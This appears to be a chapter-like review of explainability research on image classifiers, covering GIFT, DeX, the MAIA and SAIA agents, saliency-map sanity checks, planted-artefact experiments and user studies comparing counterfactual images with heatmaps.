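Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, describe a pipeline with four stages. (The results below come from the version of February 2025.)

1. An existing method makes counterfactual images. It edits each photograph in a sample until the classifier changes its label.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compares each original with its edited version and writes down what changed.
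3. A language model reads all these descriptions, together with the label before and after each edit, and proposes general hypotheses. It has no access to the classifier.
4. An image editor adds the feature named in each hypothesis to photographs that lack it, and removes it from photographs that have it. The system records how often the classifier's label changes.

The third stage is necessary because one pair of images fits many hypotheses. If changing a red metal ball to brown changes the label, the classifier may be detecting red objects, red metal objects or metal objects that aren't brown. Only a collection of pairs can distinguish between these. The fourth stage is necessary because both language models can make mistakes or invent things, and a hypothesis can sound convincing even if the classifier doesn't use the feature it describes.

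GIFT's pipeline doesn't depend on particular models. Zablocki and colleagues used a GAN-based method to make the counterfactual images of street scenes and a diffusion-based one for faces. But the first stage needs the classifier's gradients, so GIFT can't examine a classifier that returns only its predictions.

### Measuring the effect of a phrase

Editing many photographs is slow, so GIFT first drops hypotheses that look unpromising on unedited ones. A model that answers questions about images checks each photograph for the feature, and GIFT compares the answers with the classifier's labels:

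$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

Here $c$ is whether the feature is present and $y$ is the label. $H(c)$ measures the uncertainty about whether a photograph has the feature, and $I(c;y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the label removes. The score is 0% if the feature and the label are unrelated and 100% if the label determines whether the feature is present. For faces and street scenes, only features that scored at least 15% went on to the editing test.

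This filter can discard a real bias. Suppose that 1% of the photographs have a copyright tag, and that the classifier labels all of these "horse", along with enough others that half of all photographs get that label. Only 1 in 50 photographs labelled "horse" has the tag, so the label is a poor predictor of the tag. The tag therefore scores only about 12.5%, and GIFT would drop it before testing it.

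The editing test gives two scores. Let $M(x)$ be 1 if the classifier gives photograph $x$ the label of interest and 0 if it doesn't. Let $x^{+c}$ and $x^{-c}$ be the photograph with the feature added or removed, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the whole set of photographs. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\left(\sum_{x\text{ without }c}\big[M(x^{+c})-M(x)\big]+\sum_{x\text{ with }c}\big[M(x)-M(x^{-c})\big]\right)$$

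Each photograph adds 1 to the total if the edit moves the label in the predicted direction, subtracts 1 if it moves the label the other way, and adds 0 if the label stays the same. The other score, PNS (the estimated probability that the feature is a necessary and sufficient cause of the label), counts only changes in the predicted direction. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of photographs whose label moved opposite to the predicted direction.

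### Coloured objects, faces and traffic

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They trained 12 classifiers, two for each of six rules such as "contains a purple object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. When the vision-language model described the original and edited images separately, instead of describing the difference between them, the system missed the rule for eight of the 12.

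The system failed only on a classifier for red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but never combined them. When the researchers tested the combination by hand, its CaCE was 61.6%, compared with 42.9% for "red object" and 11.6% for "metal object".

Even the true rules had CaCE scores far below 100%, from 24.2% for one metal-object classifier to 71.7% for one yellow-rubber classifier. If a classifier has learned its rule and the editor works perfectly, every edit should change the label. The editor probably often failed, for instance by leaving one metal object in a picture that had three. The score therefore depends on the editor as well as the classifier, and a classifier that relies entirely on the feature can still score 24%. These conditions were also favourable, because the describing model and the editor had both been adapted to this kind of picture.

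On photographs of celebrities, GIFT examined a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young":

| Feature associated with "old" | CaCE | PNS | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses with forehead and eye wrinkles | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |
| Glasses alone | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Eye wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Wrinkled neck | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
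| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |

A receding hairline has the strongest correlation with the label of any single feature, but editing it hardly ever changes the label in the predicted direction. Editing glasses has the largest effect, though their correlation with the label is among the weakest. Without the editing test, an auditor would have looked at hairlines first. Zablocki and colleagues think the effect of glasses reflects a bias in the training data, where glasses and the label "old" occur together. StylEx also found that glasses affect a different age classifier.

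Part of the difference may come from the image editor, since adding glasses to a face is much easier than moving a hairline convincingly. The gap between the two scores for glasses also means that 4.5% of the photographs changed in the wrong direction, perhaps in some cases because the edit altered more than the glasses.

Like the flip rate, both scores miss a feature that moves the classifier's output without changing the label. Combining features can address this, though the researchers had to choose the combinations themselves. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (2026) also addresses it, by changing one property of a single image in small steps and measuring how strongly the output shifts along the way. It uses a permutation test to compare the measured effect with the effects that appear when the data are shuffled at random.

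The third test used a deliberately biased classifier from an earlier study that Zablocki co-wrote. The classifier predicts from photographs taken from the front of a car whether the car can turn right. Its training data linked vehicles in the left lane to "cannot turn right". GIFT returned three strong hypotheses for that label: dense traffic (CaCE 51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%).

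Anyone who reads the middle hypothesis can see that something is wrong, because vehicles on the left shouldn't stop a car from turning right. The pattern is harder to spot in the images, where 35% of the participants in the earlier study missed it. But the three hypotheses overlap. An editor that adds dense traffic will usually put some of it in the left lane, so the planted bias may also account for much of the 51%. Adding vehicles only on the right would show how much of the 51% is due to that bias.

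### Starting from the words

*LANCE* (2023) first uses a language model to reword a prompt that describes a photograph, then uses a diffusion model to edit the photograph to match. The tester then checks whether the classifier labels the edited image correctly. Because the language model proposes changes without input from the classifier, the method doesn't need the classifier's gradients, but it can only find weaknesses that those changes expose.

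Zablocki and colleagues tried this approach on the driving classifier, using GPT-4 to propose possible biases. GPT-4 did not propose the left lane, so testing its proposals could not have revealed that bias. They cite LANCE as an example of the approach, but their result applies to GPT-4's list, not to LANCE's own images. A newer language model might propose the left lane, and asking for a longer list would help. But language models may still miss biases that nobody suspects, because they learn from human writing, which contains little about such biases.

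*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier but uses no photographs. It adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images from it that strongly activate one of the classifier's labels. A language model then writes an explanation based on these images.

### What makes a photograph private?

Some tasks have no agreed right answer, which makes it harder to say what counts as a bias. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or public. It uses two datasets, PrivacyAlert and VISPR, whose labels differ even for similar content, such as pictures of cars or children.

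Their method, DeX, makes no edited images. It relies on OmniBind, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers in the same space, so that a photograph of a car and the word "car" get similar lists. The privacy classifier is a simple weighted sum of the numbers for an image. To explain why a photograph counts as private, DeX proceeds as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes the photograph in detail, and a language model reduces the description to tags, such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment".
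2. DeX forms every combination of one, two or three tags.
3. For each combination $c$, it computes a direction in the space from two pieces of text, one that mentions the tags and a neutral one such as "a photo of object". It then subtracts that direction from the list $x$ for the photograph:

$$\hat x = x-\frac{E(\text{text with } c)-E(\text{neutral text})}{\lVert E(\text{text with } c)-E(\text{neutral text})\rVert}$$

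4. If the classifier labels $\hat x$ "public", the combination is a possible explanation. DeX keeps up to three that give a confident new label, stay close to the original and differ from each other.

$E$ is the part of OmniBind that handles text. One explanation for a photograph of a driving licence was "license, woman, issuing agency".

DeX found at least one explanation for 99.43% of the correctly classified private photographs in PrivacyAlert and 92% of those in VISPR. Some of the explanations for VISPR are probably luck. When Baia and Cavallaro changed each list at random 200 times per photograph, at least one change gave a confident "public" label (above 0.7) for 26% of the private photographs in VISPR, compared with 3% in PrivacyAlert, and a photograph with seven tags has 63 combinations to try. Nobody can look at $\hat x$ and see what else the subtraction removed. In the researchers'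 tests, removing "baby" also weakened "one year old", which is what they wanted, but less obvious side effects would be hard to notice.

The researchers then grouped the explanations by topic. In PrivacyAlert, the private photographs were mostly about nudity, sexual material and intimate moments. In VISPR, the topics were more varied and included documents, licence plates and phones. A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may therefore learn a narrow definition of privacy and fail to flag a photograph of a passport as private. The difference in topics mostly confirms what was already known, because Baia and Cavallaro introduce PrivacyAlert as the dataset with more explicit content. They also warn that the grouping program might produce different topics with other settings.

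Several of DeX's failures led the researchers to suggest a less expected bias, that the mere presence of people may be enough to make a photograph private in these data. One of these photographs showed six people sitting around a table. Its description mentioned them, but its tags were "dining table, chairs, cups, bottle, backpacks, conversation, studies". DeX could not test the idea on these photographs because the tag it needed was missing.

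### Agents that plan their own experiments

GIFT and DeX run a fixed series of steps, whereas an agent chooses each step based on the results so far, much as a researcher does. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such agent, MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding the real images that most activate part of a network, generating and editing images, and summarising results. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham contrasts MAIA with earlier automated methods, which label or visualise data in one pass without testing the label.

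*AnyBottle* (2026), for example, uses MAIA to name visual concepts inside a network and includes the agent's instructions. The agent writes short Python programs that call its tools. It should try only one to three prompts or edits at a time, update its hypotheses after each result, and finish with a description and a short label. It has to conclude after 25 rounds.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check because an agent can settle on the wrong answer. When its agent, SAIA, reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes two sets of prompts, one describing the object with the suspected attribute and the other describing it without. An image generator turns the prompts into pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA looks at the pictures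 that didn't fit its conclusion and starts another round of experiments. It runs at most ten rounds and usually stops after two to four.

In one example, SAIA concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. But in the test images, the teddy bears that scored high were the ones a child was playing with, in a classroom or elsewhere. SAIA then narrowed its hypothesis to interaction with a child.

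SAIA needs only the classifier's scores, so it could in principle examine a classifier that runs on a company's server, which the melanoma audit could not do. However, its check compares newly generated pictures rather than two versions of the same photograph, so the pictures with a child may also be brighter or show the bear closer up. Varying the prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some things nearly always appear with children.

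### A benchmark of 130 models

Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies to measure how well SAIA does. They did not train new classifiers. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for image $x$, the model returns

$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{object and attribute present}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{object present, attribute absent}\\ \text{a low random value} & \text{object absent}\end{cases}$$

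The paper calls $\alpha$ itself the multiplier, but it also says that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency, which is true only if the multiplier is $1-\alpha$. A bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere with $\alpha=0.9$, and 0.4 with $\alpha=0.5$.

The dependencies fall into 18 categories, including the colour and material of the object, its background, and the age or gender of the person using it. Some reverse a familiar association; for example, an apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men.

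The main measure, predictiveness, is how well the agent's description predicts the model's behaviour. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If 17 of the 20 score as predicted, the predictiveness is 0.85. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended above those of three alternatives: a one-pass description of the highest-scoring images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and the best of ten MAIA-style agents. The last comparison suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit of the check.

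SAIA's lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. It chose SAIA's description in 59 to 62% of the comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA also did worse on the reversed associations. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers. If so, the agent is likely to miss hidden biases that people wouldn't expect either. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so a current model might do better.

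Ten further models each had two dependencies:

| Dependency | SAIA found both | MAIA-style agent found both |
|---|---|---|
| Full score only with both attributes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Full score with either attribute | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The result in the lower row is worrying for auditors because a classifier can easily have two separate shortcuts. A horse classifier, for example, might respond to both a copyright tag and a fence. SAIA probably stops after finding one shortcut because it already predicts the scores fairly well. An auditor could run the agent again and tell it to keep the first attribute out of all its images.

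Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models, and it found that CLIP responds more strongly to "teacher" when the background is a classroom and to "scientist" when the setting is a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8, an object detector, gave higher scores to pedestrians at crosswalks and to cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. The researchers describe these dependencies as previously undocumented.

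The findings about CLIP are hard to call biases. A person's job is seldom visible in their face or body, so the room is often the best evidence of it. Relying on the crosswalk to detect pedestrians would be more serious in a self-driving car, which also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. But the published examples show normalised scores for generated images, so we can't tell from them how many pedestrians the detector would miss. Running it on real street photographs with and without crosswalks would measure that.

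### What words leave out and what they add

A hypothesis in words is easy to check without the system that produced it. If the hypothesis is "vehicles in the left lane", for example, a person can count such vehicles in the training data, collect real photographs of them and ask a traffic engineer whether they should matter. A StylEx coordinate can't be checked in these ways until somebody has named it.

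The drawback is that the describing model may not mention the feature that matters. Such models learn from text about images, which tends to name people and objects and seldom mentions a colour cast or the grain of the picture. A describing model would have no phrase for the fine texture that let Gichoya and colleagues' networks predict race from X-rays. If an edit changed that texture and also made the ribs slightly brighter, the model would write about the ribs. Testing on the 130 benchmark models doesn't measure this weakness, because Li and colleagues specified nearly every dependency as a phrase, and the rest by age or gender, so each one already had a name.

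*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) presents a method that isolates the features the classifier's decision depends on, then uses CLIP to find text that matches them. This should keep the description from focusing on irrelevant parts of the image, but some features may have no text that fits.

An editor that works from text can also change more than the words mention. For example, a counterfactual image might show thicker eyeliner, as in the anaemia study, which the describing model calls "more make-up". If the editor then adds eyeliner and lipstick and smooths the skin, and the score for low haemoglobin rises, the test confirms "make-up", even though the classifier may respond only to the eyeliner or only to the smoother skin. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the editor leaves other features mostly unchanged.

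Some of these side effects are easy to catch. GIFT already has a model that answers questions about images, and an auditor could use it to check the edited faces for lipstick and smooth skin as well as eyeliner. A narrower edit that adds only eyeliner would then show whether eyeliner alone changes the classifier's output. But the auditor has to know which questions to ask, and if the model that describes the images missed a feature in the counterfactual image, it may also miss it in the edited one.

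## Experiments with biases planted on purpose

Researchers need classifiers with known biases to measure how often an explanation method misses a bias or suggests one that isn't there. They can make one by planting a bias, for example by stamping a hospital's initials on every X-ray of one class and training a classifier on the result. They then train a second classifier on the unstamped X-rays. Only the first learns to rely on the initials. Someone who doesn't know about the initials then looks at explanations of both classifiers. A useful method should let that person identify the biased classifier without suggesting a bias in the other. Li and colleagues' 130 benchmark models test automated agents in the same way.

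### An earlier warning about heatmaps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started with the simpler question of whether a heatmap depends on the classifier at all. In one test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the last. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. In both tests, the heatmap should change a great deal, because the network lacks the learned patterns that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

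Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's layers, but Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals when it computes the gradient, produced almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. So did its combination with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out stripes and pointed ears. The sharper, more convincing maps therefore revealed less about the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no classifier.

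*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, on the grounds that other factors can confound the comparison between a trained network and a randomised one. On specially designed tasks, guided and ordinary backpropagation did equally well on a modified version of the checks. Even a heatmap that passes the checks, and so depends on the classifier, can fail to reveal a bias.

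### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (12,282 training images), grading arthritis from a knee X-ray (5,778), and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted three artefacts, each in a single class. The hospital tag "MGH" and a pattern of vertical stripes were easy to see. The third was a blurred background, which they call "non-visible" because it doesn't stand out.

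To confirm that a classifier had picked up the bias, they took images that it placed in other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many moved into the class $j$ where they had planted it:

$$\text{score}=P\big[f(x\text{ with artefact})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted label. The researchers called a classifier biased if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. The score is a flip rate for an edit they made themselves, so it doesn't depend on an image generator.

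They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** They used four types based on gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- **Concept scores.** A method called TCAV measures how sensitive a label's logit is to a concept, such as "wrist". The user has to choose the concept and supply example images of it.
- **Rankings of training images.** Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the classifier's answer for a given image.

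The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to measure how alike two heatmaps look. They called 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives some of the results. An "ideal map" marks only the artefact.

| Task | Heatmap | Biased classifier's map and ideal map, tag | Biased classifier's map and ideal map, blur | Clean classifier's map and ideal map, tag | Biased and clean classifiers' maps, images without the tag |
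|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees | plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The heatmaps usually marked the tag when it was in the image and the classifier relied on it. Under the same conditions, they failed on the blur, with scores from 0.13 to 0.35. A blurred background covers much of the picture and has no sharp outline to highlight. Even if a heatmap coloured the whole background, a viewer might suspect the grass or the furniture instead of the blur.

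The false alarms are just as serious. On the dog photographs, the clean classifier's plain gradient map matched the ideal map for the tag more closely (0.76) than the biased classifier's did (0.71). Someone comparing such maps could easily conclude that the wrong classifier was biased. One likely reason is that printed letters have sharp edges, which some heatmaps highlight whether or not the classifier uses them.

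An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may have only ordinary images without one. The last column of the table shows the results of simulating this situation. They don't clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that heatmaps can't reveal an unknown artefact. Only Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the two classifiers. For the other three types of heatmap, the scores of 0.32 to 0.42 count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. The difference may have nothing to do with the bias, because two clean classifiers trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps. An auditor also normally has only one classifier, with no clean version to compare it with.

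The other two kinds of explanation had a similar weakness. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes if the user tested that concept, and it was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. It struggled with blur even when the user tested for it. If the user tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores for biased and clean classifiers did not differ significantly. Another version finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and segmentation did not work for stripes or blur.

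Influence functions helped if the user happened to choose an image with the artefact, since more of the top-ranked training images then had it too. But the bias also made the explanation look more reliable, because more of the top images belonged to the same class as the image being explained, which is a common sign of a good ranking.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only half the groups about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

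| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Biased, no warning | Clean, warning | Biased, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the biased classifier. Unwarned people who used heatmaps or TCAV gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the clean classifier, so the explanations may have made them somewhat more cautious. Those who used influential training images gave both classifiers a median of 3, which suggests that they doubted both rather than detected the bias.

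A rating is also an indirect measure of what people noticed. Someone can give a 3 because the heatmap looks odd, without connecting that to the tag. An auditor needs to name the artefact, because a vague sense that something is wrong isn't enough to correct the bias.

### Information that a program can find and a person can't

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a bias even if people don't see it. They measured this by training a program, which can be called the detector, to do the user's job:

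1. For each artefact, train 100 biased and 100 clean classifiers from different random starting points.
2. Take 70 of each and produce explanations for many images. Label every explanation "biased" or "clean" according to the classifier it came from.
3. Train the detector to predict this label from the explanation alone.
4. Test the detector on new images and the remaining 60 classifiers. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

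A score of 0.5 means that the detector is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect detector, the average penalty for wrong answers, measured in bits, would be

$$\text{loss}=1-D_{JS}(P_{\text{biased}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $P_{\text{biased}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two groups of classifiers. $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors rarely come close enough to perfect for this formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

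Accuracy means the same thing for every kind of explanation, whereas the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues depend on the kind. Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with SSIM. For pictures of simple shapes, they made artificial heatmaps, some perfect and others pure noise. Compared with the ideal map, the perfect heatmaps had an SSIM of 1.000 and the noise had 0.965. The detector separated them much better, with accuracies of 82.3% and 51.2%. X-rays are more complex than these pictures, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they are a reason to distrust small differences in the table of heatmap results.

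The researchers then tested real methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. To plant the biases, they added a small square, a stripe, or noise that covered the whole image.

| Images | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| dSprites | influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
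| dSprites | concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes | influential training images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3dshapes | concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every score is above 50%. On 3dshapes, the detector was right at least 98.4% of the time, even for heatmaps of images that had no artefact and did not belong to the class where the researchers had planted one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

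Suppose, for example, that a heatmap has 64 by 64 cells and that a bias makes each cell brighter by a tenth of its normal variation. Nobody would notice this in any one cell. But if the cells vary independently, the average of all 4,096 varies only 1/64 as much as a single cell. The shift in the average is then 6.4 times its normal variation, so a program that averages the cells could identify nearly every biased classifier. Neighbouring cells in real heatmaps vary together, which weakens the effect, but a detector can still combine many faint differences.

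The detector also has an advantage that no auditor has, because it learns from 140 correctly labelled classifiers, and the biased ones all share the bias it will meet in the test. To build such a detector, an auditor would already need to know which artefact to plant. A detector trained on squares might not recognise a classifier that relies on stripes, and the main results don't include a test of this. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that uninformed people failed to reject biased classifiers.

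### Why the result doesn't settle the case of StylEx

Neither study tested generated counterfactual images, so the failures that Adebayo and colleagues report don't necessarily apply to StylEx. There is good reason to expect a different result, because a heatmap can only colour what is already in the image. On an X-ray without a tag, it can't show that a tag would matter. StylEx looks for edits that raise a label's logit. If adding "MGH" has a large effect, one of the edited images could show the letters appearing, and an auditor who had never thought of tags could read them. An edited image might also show a background becoming blurred, which no heatmap can do.

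This works only if the generator can draw the tag, which appears on young children's X-rays, and change it without also changing the bones. If an auditor trains the generator on X-rays from another hospital that doesn't use the tag, none of the edits will add one.

### Counterfactual images against a sorted grid

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave people a different kind of counterfactual image and asked them which attributes a classifier used. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. Some leg positions are equally likely for both animals, which makes those pictures ambiguous. In the ambiguous pictures, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using colour. The shape of the blocks also varied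 with the animal, except in the ambiguous pictures. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

The researchers controlled the program that draws the animals, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure its true effect on the classifier without relying on a trained generator.

They made the counterfactual images with an invertible neural network. Such a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$ and can turn the list back into exactly the same image. The classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the list, so moving the list along the weights $w$ changes the logit by a known amount:

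$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)+b,\qquad \tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big),\qquad f(\tilde x)-f(x)=\alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. One network serves as both classifier and generator, so the generator can't leave out a detail that the classifier uses, whereas a StyleGAN2 generator can. But the edit changes all the relevant attributes together, while StylEx tries to change only one.

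As a simple baseline, participants saw 50 unedited pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's logit from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. In a preliminary study with the sorted grid, only 49% of 43 people recognised that colour mattered, so a better method had room to improve.

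The main study had 240 participants. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, which left 192. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the true effects and the share of correct answers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in logit changes explained by a linear relationship with the attribute.

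| Attribute | Relevant | Labels flipped by changing it | $R^2$ | Correct with sorted grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | yes | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | no | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
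| Posture | no | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the sorted grid (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted they would be. The counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, with 82.3% correct answers against 59.2% with the grid. This result matters most for finding hidden biases, because colour was the attribute that people using the grid tended to miss. It is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the researchers had not planned to analyse the attributes separately.

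The counterfactual images also caused false alarms. People with the grid were right about the background 95.8% of the time, compared with 79.0% for people with counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues measured the edited images with a separate network and found that the background changed slightly, by 0.045, compared with 0.662 for leg position on the same scale. Twelve participants noticed the change and concluded that the background was relevant. StylEx could mislead people in the same way when an edit unintentionally changes an irrelevant feature.

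The participants who suspected the background had some reason to, since changing it flipped 2.6% of the labels, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. But changing the background pushed the logit up or down unpredictably, while changing the shape moved it in a more consistent direction. Participants couldn't easily have known that "relevant" meant having a consistent effect.

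Participants' written answers point to another difficulty, as many expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. They saw a few blue Stretchies and decided that colour couldn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while others realised that colour can influence a classifier without determining every prediction.

Each question named the attribute, so the study measures whether people can judge a given attribute but doesn't test whether they would think of one, such as colour, unprompted. It does avoid the indirect question that Adebayo and colleagues asked, which was whether people would recommend a classifier for use. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people would call a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

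### Counterfactual images against heatmaps

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactual images with heatmaps on chest X-rays. Their method uses CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images between two classes, such as healthy and diseased lungs, with one for each direction. An ordinary CycleGAN learns from the dataset's labels and doesn't use the classifier, so the researchers added a penalty when the classifier doesn't give the translated image the intended label. This raised the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed, from 37.75% to 94.68%.

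The classifier was 91.7% accurate at distinguishing normal lungs from lungs with the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia. The researchers assigned each of 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in healthcare, to one of three types of explanation. One group could move a slider to blend each X-ray into its counterfactual version. The second group saw heatmaps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's output back through its layers. The third saw patches highlighted by LIME, which tests how parts of the image affect the output.

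Everyone tried to predict the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified, and learned its actual answer after each one. People with counterfactual images did much better, by 1.47 standard deviations over LRP and 1.55 over LIME. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the counterfactual group would beat one from the LRP group about 85% of the time. The counterfactual group also described what the classifier used more accurately. They more often mentioned cloudiness, while people with heatmaps tended to name organs or regions.

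The prediction task probably overstates the benefit of counterfactual images. A counterfactual image shows the opposite of the classifier's answer, so if the slider makes the lungs clearer, the classifier must have said "pneumonia". Participants could learn this rule from the feedback without understanding much about the classifier. The heatmaps did not reveal the answer so directly. The written descriptions are better evidence, and they showed a smaller advantage of 0.85 standard deviations over LRP and 0.66 over LIME.

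The study had no planted bias, since cloudiness is a real sign of pneumonia. The researchers chose this task partly because they expected heatmaps to do badly with a change in texture. The study also had no group that saw only X-rays and the classifier's answers. Sixt and colleagues found such a baseline hard to beat, so a method that outperforms heatmaps may still be no better than showing people the X-rays and the classifier's answers.

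Mertes and colleagues also report that people shown counterfactual images trusted the classifier more than people shown LRP heatmaps. More trust doesn't necessarily help someone looking for a bias. People shown LIME explanations trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group, although they were much worse at predicting its answers.

### No blinded test of StylEx

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to use StylEx to find a planted bias without telling them what it was. StylEx's user studies tested whether people could recognise and name the edits, not whether they could pick out a biased classifier. DeGrave and colleagues used a red dot to test a different generator for false alarms, without any users. The driving study that Zablocki co-wrote gave people counterfactual images for a deliberately biased classifier, and 35% of participants missed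 the bias.

More recently, Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers with and without a planted gender bias to evaluate DEXTER. They asked people to rate how well its written reports reflected the bias, which is a different task from finding a bias in edited images. In a separate comparison, 100 online workers judged how closely DEXTER's images resembled the regions marked by heatmaps, but this doesn't test whether the images or the heatmaps reveal a bias.

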